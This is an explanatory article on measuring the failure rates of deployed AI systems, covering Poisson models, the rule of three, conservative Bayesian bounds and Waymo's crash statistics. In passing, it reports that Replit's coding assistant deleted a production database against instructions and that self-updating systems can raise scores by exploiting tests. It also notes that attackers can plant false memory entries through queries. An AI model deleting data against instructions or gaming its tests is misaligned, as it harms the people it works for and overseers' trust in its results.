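# Measuring the failure rates of AI systems in use, including systems that change after release

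## What a failure rate is and what it needs

The failure rate of a system is the number of times it fails divided by the amount of use in which it could have failed. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea to nineteenth-century insurers, who needed to price life and maritime policies profitably. Engineers later applied it to machines. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). AI systems now drive taxis, read medical scans, answer customers' questions and, as *agents*, carry out long tasks by calling software tools on their own. Anyone who buys, regulates or insures such a system has reason to want to know its failure rate.

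A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, but measuring it is harder than doing the division. A *failure* is an event, defined in advance, in which the system does not perform its intended function or does something unacceptable. An *incident* is a reported event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Many failures never become incidents because nobody notices them or they cause no harm. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, measured in miles, conversations, tool calls or patients. Records of AI failures often omit it.

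### The three parts of a reliability claim

A failure rate such as "one failure per thousand" cannot be checked on its own. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires it to come with a definition of failure, the operating conditions and the evidence. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) used failure, time and environment. The newer scheme replaces time with evidence, though it still ties reliability to a stated period.

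An AI system's failure rate depends more on how failure is defined than a pump's does. Pan and colleagues count policy violations, privacy breaches and unauthorised actions as failures even when the final result is correct. They also count a right answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the question to a human. Both choices are debatable. The first requires someone to judge the reasoning that a language model writes out, which Pan and colleagues warn can be a fluent rationalisation after the fact. The second needs a limit, because otherwise a system that passed every question to a human would have no recorded failures.

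Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and environment for which the claim is made. Hong and colleagues observe that a machine-learning system's training data form part of that environment, so an object absent from the data lies outside the conditions for which the system was built. This makes the boundary hard to draw, because nobody has a list of everything that a large training set lacks.

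Evidence means tests before release, plus monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. Pan and colleagues want it to come from the exact configuration in service. A *version* is one such configuration, a fixed combination of model, prompts, tools and surrounding software.

### Failures per demand, per hour and per mile

Some systems run only when someone calls on them, such as a chat assistant or a system that reads scans. Each reply or scan reading counts as one demand. The natural measure for these systems is the *failure probability per demand*, which Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, estimate as the number of failed demands divided by the total number of demands.

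Other systems run continuously, and their failures are measured as a rate. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary*, written for nuclear plant analysts, defines the rate λ so that λ × Δt is approximately the expected number of failures in a short period Δt. A rate can exceed 1, and it can't be interpreted without its unit.

An agent's failure rate can be stated per call or per hour, and the choice affects how reliable the agent appears. Suppose each tool call fails with probability 0.001 and the agent makes 200 calls an hour. It then has an average of 0.2 failures per hour. If failures are independent, the probability that a 50-call task has no failures is 0.999^50, or about 0.95. A seller could therefore truthfully advertise a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per call for a product that has a failure in about one task in twenty.

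Reliability theory began with things that fail once. Let T be the moment at which a unit fails, R(t) the probability that it survives beyond t, and f(t) the probability density of T. The *hazard function* is

h(t) = f(t) / R(t).

The failure rate at time t is the rate at which units still working at that time fail in the next instant, so it excludes units that have already failed. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading.

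Most AI systems in service keep running after a failure. A chatbot, for example, gives a false answer and takes the next question a second later. For a system that fails, is repaired or restarted, and continues running, the basic quantity is N(t), the cumulative number of failures up to time t. M(t) is the average of N(t) over many similar systems, and its slope is the rate of occurrence of failures at time t. The *mean time between failures* is the average gap between one failure and the next. If the rate is a constant λ, this gap is 1/λ, so 0.2 failures per hour means an average of five hours between failures.

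Sources disagree on the terms. NIST calls it incorrect to speak of failure rates or hazard rates for repairable systems. Idaho National Laboratory uses "failure rate" for both repairable and non-repairable systems and reserves "hazard rate" for units that fail only once. Mishra and colleagues class AI systems as repairable but still apply the hazard function to them, which NIST considers incorrect. For AI in use, the workable definition of a failure rate is failures per unit of exposure, and exposure need not be measured in time. Hong and colleagues suggest miles for vehicles and the number of calls for an algorithm.

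### Chance variation and more than chance

The simplest model of N(t) is the *Poisson process*: failures arrive independently of one another at a constant rate λ. After an exposure E the expected count is λE, and the probability of exactly k failures is

P(N = k) = (λE)^k × e^(−λE) / k!

An assistant that fails 0.1 times per 1,000 conversations and has 20,000 conversations a month will fail twice a month on average. Even if nothing about it changes, it will have no failures in about 14 per cent of months and five or more in about 5 per cent. A manager who praised a month with no failures and investigated one with five would be reacting to random variation.

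In a Poisson process, the variance of the count equals its mean. Real counts often vary more than that, which is called *overdispersion*. A week of fog, a faulty update, or one customer who meets the same bug forty times can cause it. Statisticians measure it with φ, the ratio of the observed variance to the variance the Poisson model predicts. A value near 1 means that the model's variance fits.

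Pan and colleagues computed φ for disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, at four companies that tested automated cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The ratio was 1.09 for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. The standard error of an estimated trend grows with the square root of φ. Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by an estimated 2.1 per cent a month. Under the Poisson assumption, this estimate was almost two standard errors from zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement. After correcting for φ, it was well within the range of chance, and Pan and colleagues conclude that monitoring should continue. The correction widens the error bars but does not show whether the extra scatter came from bad months, a changing fleet or different routes.

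### A rate over which population?

In classical reliability work, the population is every unit that a factory could make from one design. For AI, "population" can mean at least five things: separate machines, such as cars with their own sensors; copies of one model running on many servers; sites, such as hospitals; users; or successive versions of a product. An analyst will get different results from the same log depending on which of these they treat as the unit.

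An average failure rate does not show how failures are spread across a population. A rate of one failure per 1,000 conversations might mean that every user faces that risk, or that 99 users in 100 never see a failure while the remaining one, who writes in an unusual dialect or works on an unusual task, sees one in every ten conversations. The way the rate is spread over users, tasks, sites, copies or versions is called the *reliability distribution*.

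Two copies of a model with the same weights (the numbers fixed in training) share every defect in them, whereas two pumps of the same design differ a little in metal and wear. A defect that makes many copies fail in the same way is a *common-cause failure*. Suppose that one copy checks another's work and each misses 1 per cent of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss one error in 10,000. If they always missed the same errors, the second copy would add nothing, and one error in 100 would still get through. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which the failures of agents built on the same model were too strongly correlated for their reliabilities to be multiplied in the usual way. Mishra and colleagues nonetheless approximate the reliability of an AI system as a product of five factors, for data, model, computing, software and people, but concede that the assumption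 of independence may need closer study. Because copies share defects, a thousand copies running for one hour can also provide much less evidence than the total of a thousand hours suggests.

Successive versions of an AI system form a population only in a loose sense. Mishra and colleagues call AI systems "better than new" repairable systems because developers intend each release to outperform the last. Releases may fall short of that aim, since a repair can leave a system better, the same or worse, as NIST notes of repairable systems in general. A failure rate pooled over versions also partly measures software that nobody can use any more.

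### Why a benchmark average is something else

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, usually scored by the share a model gets right. The share it gets wrong measures failure on those questions, which may differ from its failure rate in use. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the institute's statistical guidance for AI evaluation, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Its uncertainty is larger because the benchmark contains only a sample of them, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

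Even generalized accuracy describes performance only on questions like those in the benchmark, and benchmark designers seldom draw their questions at random from what users ask. Suppose a model fails on 2 per cent of easy requests and 30 per cent of hard ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it fails 16 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent of real requests are hard, it fails on 3.4 per cent of them overall. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes the model in use, and calculating it requires knowing what share of real requests are hard.

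An average also hides different patterns of failure. In an example from NIST, a group of language models averaged roughly 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from one question to another. A user who tries again after a failure is more likely to succeed when the outcome varies from run to run than when the question is beyond the model. Rabanser and colleagues add that accuracy does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. They mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, as one of several agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments. Such cases show that a system can do well in an assessment and later fail badly, but without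 data on exposure they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

"Benchmark" has another meaning in road safety, where a *benchmark rate* is the rate of a comparison group, such as human drivers on the same roads.

### A worked example

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia decided a case about an Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer inaccurate information on bereavement fares. Suppose two airlines each run a similar chatbot for a month and count a conversation as a failure if the chatbot makes a false statement about fares or refunds. The first chatbot fails 120 times and the second 40 times, but the first has held eight times as many conversations, so its failure rate is lower.

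A wider definition of failure also includes needless handovers, in which the assistant passes a customer to a human even though the airline's published rules answer the question. The first assistant, the more cautious one, makes 2,000 needless handovers and the second makes 60. No conversation contains both kinds of failure. All the figures are invented.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
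| Conversations | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| False statements | 120 | 40 |
| False statements per 1,000 conversations | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| False statements and needless handovers | 2,120 | 100 |
| Both kinds per 1,000 conversations | 5.3 | 2.0 |

The first assistant looks three times worse by raw count, but it is clearly better per conversation, and under the wider definition it is worse again. A legal department might reasonably prefer the narrow definition, while the manager who staffs the telephones might prefer the wide one. Whichever definition is used, it has to be chosen before anyone looks at the counts.

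The California records contain the first of these reversals. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had 58 disengagements and a rate of 0.593, about seven times as high. Pony AI had the fewest, 43, but ranked third of the four companies by rate. We can't tell from these files whether a wider definition would reorder the companies again. A disengagement is counted only when a human takes over or the system gives up control, so the files omit hazardous driving that led to neither. Pan and colleagues warn against filling this gap by simply adding crashes to the total, because crashes are rarer and far more severe than disengagements.

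### The assumption that nothing changes

All of these calculations assume that the failure process is *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time. Engineers use versions of the Poisson model in which the rate can rise or fall to describe *reliability growth*, the fall in the failure rate as developers find and repair defects. The standard versions assume that the rate follows a smooth curve, but a deployed AI system can change abruptly and in several ways at once.

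New users and new inputs change the mix of requests. If the share of hard requests in the earlier example rises from 5 to 30 per cent, perhaps because the product has been opened to professionals, the failure rate rises from 3.4 to 10.4 per cent even though the model hasn't changed. *Drift* is a change over time in inputs, use or behaviour that can alter the failure rate. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies the mood of social media posts and begins to misread them as slang evolves. In fraud detection, the inputs change partly in response to the system, because criminals develop new techniques.

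Changes to a system's tools can cause failures even when no component is faulty. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure from a document store. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong repair follows. A change in the format of the data a tool returns can cause similar failures.

Silent updates are harder to handle from outside the provider. A provider may replace the model, its hidden instructions or a safety filter while keeping the product's name. A customer's log then contains results from two versions without showing where the change happened, and a failure rate computed from it may not describe either version. Pan and colleagues ask operators to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, but operators can do this only if they learn of the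 change.

Retained memory makes failures less independent, as well as making their rate less constant. Idaho National Laboratory treats successive demands on a non-repairable system as demands on identical copies, with no order in time. A chat model that starts every conversation afresh nearly fits this description. If an assistant keeps memories between conversations, however, one false entry can cause failures in every later conversation with that user, so failures cluster. Attackers can also plant such entries through ordinary queries. After some months, two assistants that started out identical may differ as much as two versions of a system.

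The last kind of change is learning after release. When a system trains on its users' feedback, Mishra and colleagues expect its reliability to fluctuate, especially if much of the feedback comes from novices. Some systems may also modify themselves, keeping the changes that raise their scores on a test. But a system can raise its score by exploiting the test, and a change it keeps can damage abilities it already had. Pan and colleagues would therefore treat every such change as a repair that creates a new version, test it independently, and compare N(t) before and after. Under that rule, each version of a system that updates itself every night gets only one day of exposure.

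## How much operation a reliability claim requires

How much one day of operation reveals about reliability depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose that a new version of a customer-service assistant handles 3,000 conversations on its first day and a reviewer finds no failures. Dividing failures by conversations gives a rate of zero, which is not a credible estimate. But the result does rule out a high failure rate, and a short calculation gives the upper limit.

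### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a conversation fails, and suppose that conversations fail independently of one another. The probability of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run of this length would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

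p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the assistant, 3,000 clean conversations give an upper bound of one failure in 1,000. The approximation is already good at n = 30, where it gives 10 per cent and the exact bound is 9.5 per cent. Other confidence levels only change the constant, to 4.6 for 99 per cent and 0.7 for 50 per cent.

The bound means that if p were above one in 1,000, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95 per cent probability of being below one in 1,000, because that probability also depends on what one believed about p before the test.

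### When a few failures have occurred

When an operator has observed failures, the Poisson model gives an exact confidence interval for the expected number. For three failures, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the expected number were 0.62, the chance of three or more failures would be 2.5 per cent. If it were 8.77, the chance of three or fewer would be 2.5 per cent.

| Events observed | Expected number, 95 per cent interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
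|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 |

Dividing both ends of the interval by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. Three crashes in 10 million miles give an estimate of 0.3 per million miles and an interval from 0.06 to 0.88. The familiar shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would put the lower end below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

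Comparisons between two small counts are even weaker. If two operators with the same true crash rate drive the same distance and have nine crashes between them, a split of six to three or more uneven would happen about half the time.

### Failures too rare to test for

The rule of three requires an impractical amount of testing when the target failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft control software with a permitted failure probability of 10^−9 over a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, for a single computer on test. Ten thousand computers running together would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate.

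Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the limit. One is to repair each bug as it appears and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six recorded stages of debugging. Butler and Finelli extended the fitted curve to the aircraft target and found that reaching it would require removing 23 bugs. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, even if the curve remained accurate down to the target.

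Testing faster than real time helps only some systems. If software receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the aircraft target takes 1.3 years of testing. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so it gains nothing. An AI system that reads a few scans an hour can be run faster than in service, since a laboratory can process thousands of stored scans overnight. But somebody must decide whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often makes a test slower than real operation.

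The remaining option is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the majority decides, and each version fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the majority is wrong only about three times in a trillion executions. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. A feasible test also can't rule out rare joint failures. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

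Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by a different calculation. They start from an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one, and a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000. It needs a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of surviving another billion. Being 95 per cent confident that its mean time to failure is at least a billion hours requires three billion failure-free hours.

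Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to be found first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure after the 40th was 1/22 of the test time accumulated by then, and after the 130th it was 1/70.

### The 275 million miles

Most AI products have no target near 10^−9, so they need less operation to support a reliability claim. Cars fall in between. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, a fleet that drove 275 million miles without a death would show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate was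 no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free exposure |
|---|---|
| At most 1 failure per 1,000 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
| At most 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
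| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The 275 million miles is a minimum, and requiring a fleet to drive that far without a death would be a poor test. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5 per cent chance of none. A fleet 20 per cent safer would average 2.4 deaths and have only a 9 per cent chance of none. Even a fleet ten times safer would have at least one death about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet that is 20 per cent safer must drive to show a statistically significant difference. It would have an even chance of doing so after 5 billion miles and an 80 per cent chance after 11 billion. A fleet 5 per cent safer would need 215 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance.

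When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, passed one million miles with no human at the wheel in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). One million miles was too few to support even the crash claim in the table. Driverless fleets have since covered many times that distance, so hundreds of millions of miles now look achievable.

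But Kalra and Paddock asked what test driving could prove before the public used the cars. The later miles came largely from carrying passengers, so the evidence arrived after people had taken the risk. Those miles also span many software versions, and large fleets rarely go without a death over that distance. With one death in the record, the constant in the bound rises from 3 to 4.7, and the distance needed for the same claim rises from 275 million to 435 million miles.

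### Starting from a partial belief

All these calculations ignore what engineers know before testing begins. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge: the analyst chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, then updates it with the test results to get a *posterior*. But nobody can justify a whole distribution. An engineer might defend the statement "I am 90 per cent confident that the design meets its goal", but choosing a full distribution to fit that statement adds assumptions that nobody has examined. When the record contains few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

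*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the statement about the prior that the engineer can defend. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, so the method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim and reports that confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to automated cars using the same human fatality rate as Kalra and Paddock.

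The claim is that the probability of a fatality per mile is at most p = 1.09 × 10^−8, the human rate. The engineering goal is a hundred times lower, ε = 1.09 × 10^−10. Before road testing, the engineers have confidence θ that the car meets this goal. After n miles without a death, the worst prior puts all its weight on two values. The share θ sits exactly at ε, the least safe rate that still meets the goal. The rest sits just above p, where the car narrowly fails the claim and has the best chance of looking safe. The posterior confidence in the claim is then

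C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Take θ = 0.9. The odds that the car is good begin at 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, and a confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by about 1 + (p − ε), so after n miles they have grown by a factor of e^(n(p − ε)). Setting 9 × e^(n(p − ε)) = 19 gives

n = ln(19/9) / (1.079 × 10^−8) ≈ 69 million miles,

a quarter of the RAND figure. With θ = 0.1, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the distance rises to 476 million miles.

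The result depends heavily on θ. At θ = 0.5, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND figure. At θ = 0.95, it gives zero, because the engineers were already as confident as the claim requires. The method guards against unexamined assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it takes θ as given. Setting θ at 0.9 rather than 0.5 reduces the required driving by 200 million miles, so a regulator should examine θ at least as closely as the mileage. Zhao and colleagues also show that, under this prior belief, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal ε.

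With θ = 0.9, a single death raises the distance needed for the human-rate claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the calculation also needs a floor, a rate that no car could beat because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10^−15 per mile. The worst prior now puts the weight θ on this floor instead of on ε. A car that good would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against the belief that the car is good. If the floor were 10^−12, the distance would be about 0.9 billion miles. No road test could distinguish those two floors, so the distance needed after a death depends partly on a number that is close to a guess.

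### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three and the conservative calculation both assume that trials are independent, that the test resembles real use, that somebody notices every failure and that the system stays the same. If any of these assumptions is false, the reliability claim is usually too optimistic.

Suppose the 3,000 conversations came from 30 users with 100 conversations each, and a fault affects either all of a user's conversations or none. The test then contains 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Testing copies of one model that share a defect also reduces the number of independent trials. If requests fail independently, differences in difficulty only make the bound slightly too cautious, because a fixed list of requests is less likely to produce no failures when some are harder than others than when all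 have the same average difficulty.

A test harder than real use makes the system look worse than it is, but a test with too few hard requests is more dangerous because it can make the system look better. If only 30 of the 3,000 conversations were hard, the failure rate on hard ones could be as high as 10 per cent. If hard requests make up 5 per cent of real use, they alone could cause five failures per 1,000, five times the claimed bound. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody knows how to convert software reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another. They give the example of an operating system whose reliability differs greatly from site to site.

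Missed failures always make the claim too optimistic. If reviewers catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they never recognise a certain kind of failure, a clean record gives no bound on its rate. False alarms make the claim too pessimistic.

Some failures are hard to label even with a complete log. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, braking may or may not have been necessary. An analyst has to simulate what the car would have done otherwise, so the label depends on the simulation.

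Salako and Muhammad also examine records that count failures without giving their type. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. A coarser log would show only four failures, which could also be four missed dangers. They show that making pessimistic choices about whatever such a log leaves out can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Zhao and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with priors. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, so an analyst who uses one in place of the other will be too optimistic.

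When a system changes, its pooled record understates the current version's reliability if repairs have worked and overstates it if an update has introduced a fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that the damage from one bad repair has no upper limit. For cars, Zhao and colleagues defend a constant failure rate as a first approximation when a simple, unchanging backup system determines most of the overall risk. They concede that retraining the driving model changes the failures that the backup has to catch.

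A developer can also restart the count after every failure without fixing anything. A failure-free run of any length will eventually occur by chance, so the 95 per cent confidence claimed from it will be meaningless.

### Evidence from outside the test

Evidence other than test mileage could in principle justify a high θ, but each kind rests on a claim that needs its own support. People usually respond to these calculations by pointing out that developers also have design arguments, records of near misses and simulators. Kalra and Paddock also call for other methods to supplement road tests.

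Littlewood and Strigini use a developer's track record to estimate the probability that its next project will meet its reliability goal. If all n earlier projects met theirs and the observer started with no knowledge of the developer's success rate, that probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A θ of 0.9 would take eight successes, all on systems similar to the new one. But in Zhao and colleagues' example, where the goal is one death per nine billion miles, showing that even one earlier car had met that goal would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

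Arguments that a design is safe often rely on a backup. Suppose a car's driving model makes a potentially fatal error every 100,000 miles and a simple monitor misses one such error in 1,000. The combined rate is one death per 100 million miles, close to the rate for human drivers. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate of one in 1,000 requires the monitor to catch 3,000 errors in a row. Those errors would take 300 million miles to appear on the road, even though both rates look modest enough to test. Engineers can produce them faster by staging errors on a track or in software, provided the staged errors resemble real ones. If the monitor and driving model share a camera, the most important errors may be those in which a camera problem makes both fail. A mathematical proof can help with a simple monitor, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may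 omit the condition that causes a crash.

Precursor events such as hard braking or disengagements are common enough for their rates to be measured. They can be used to estimate the rate of deaths only if the ratio between the two is stable, and an update can change that ratio. Disengagements may fall because the car drives better or because its human supervisors trust it more. Zhao and colleagues think a forecast of the disengagement trend is useful for planning but unsuitable as the direct basis of a safety claim.

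Simulation offers the most exposure. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, 36 times the RAND minimum. Those miles are evidence of reliability only to the extent that the simulator produces dangerous situations at the right frequency and other road users behave in it as they would on real roads. Engineers often make rare situations more common in the simulator, then scale the results back down to match the frequency they expect on real roads. If dangerous cut-ins are actually three times as common as they assumed, the estimated risk from cut-ins will be a third of the true risk.

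Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini expect only a modest gain when the target is extreme. They see more promise in designing the wider system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time let safety assessors assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, and any further reliability had to come from separate protection. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 representative demands without a failure, which is feasible in a test laboratory.

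If a developer cannot reduce the amount of operation required, it can limit how many people bear the risk while there is little evidence. Salako and Muhammad cite *confidence bootstrapping*, a scheme by Bishop and colleagues for automated vehicles, in which a small fleet operates first and each period of safe driving supports a larger deployment.

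## Crash rates of automated vehicles

Among AI systems in use, automated cars have the best records of both failures and exposure. Crashes are hard to overlook, US federal rules require companies to report them, and Waymo publishes how many miles its cars have driven with no human at the wheel. Turning these records into a crash rate comparable to that of human drivers still takes several steps, and mileage data are missing for companies other than Waymo.

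### What companies have to report

In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first ordered companies to report crashes of automated cars. The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and *Level 2* systems, which steer, brake and accelerate but require a human driver to keep watching the road.

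The order defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that touched nothing still counts as involved if someone alleges that its driving contributed to another vehicle's crash. The company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the reports include crashes in which the system had just handed control back to a human.

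| Crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Monthly | No report |
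| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The exemption in the last row, for automated driving systems, dates from June 2025. Before then, companies had to report these crashes too. The total number of reports could therefore have dropped that summer even if no car drove better, so a trend in the raw total across that date is weak evidence of a change in driving performance.

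The order does not require companies to report mileage. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the reporting scheme, NHTSA declined to add mileage because, it said, the order exists to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The agency can still demand mileage when it investigates a particular company. It expected about 5,425 reportable crashes a year from automated driving systems and 3,704 reports from Level 2 systems. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details, so anyone counting crashes first needs to merge duplicate reports.

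California has its own reporting rules for test cars. In 2020, companies had to report each collision within ten days and, once a year, every disengagement and each test car's monthly miles (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*). These reports do include exposure, measured in miles, but the cars had a human in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

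### From crash reports to a rate

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on a public data hub. It measures exposure in *rider-only* miles, those driven without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted 271.3 million of them: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

The failures are crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA. Waymo sorts them by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car, regardless of who was at fault. The widest main category is any reported injury, and the narrowest is a death or an injury that the police recorded as incapacitating. Another is an airbag deployment in any vehicle. Waymo leaves minor scrapes out of the main comparison because many human drivers never report theirs.

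To match police records, Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was properly parked. The first exclusion means that if a Waymo brakes oddly and two other cars collide as a result, the crash isn't counted in Waymo's rate, even though the Waymo counts as involved under the federal order.

Comparisons also depend on whether a rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts crashed Waymo vehicles, so the second is the right kind of figure to compare it with. Using the first would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

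Waymo calculates the human benchmark rate from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. The rate covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo weights each part of a city by the share of its miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each. Their average rate is 4 crashes per million miles. If Waymo drives 80 per cent of its miles in the centre, the weighted benchmark is 5.2.

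The last adjustment applies only to the broadest injury category. NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the crash rate for human drivers to compensate.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
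| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The counts in the table are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes, and they can be used to check the uncertainty. Waymo uses exact 95 per cent Poisson intervals for its rates. For three serious crashes, the interval is again 0.62 to 8.77. Over 271.3 million miles, that is 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.21. It is also 1 to 15 per cent of the 58 crashes expected at the human rate, a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. For the 183 injury crashes, the interval is 157 to 212, a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent.

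These calculations treat the human rate as exactly known. Waymo's method for calculating the percentage differences allows for chance in both counts, but this changes little. When Waymo varied the mileage behind the human rate in a worked example, the interval hardly changed once that mileage passed 100 million. The human benchmarks are based on billions of miles, so nearly all the chance variation comes from Waymo's small counts.

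Some serious crashes may be missing from the count because Waymo classifies them from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. A few unknown cases could not overturn the result, though, because the count would have to rise from 3 to 44 before its interval reached the 58 crashes expected at the human rate.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its total is still just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need even if it had no deaths.

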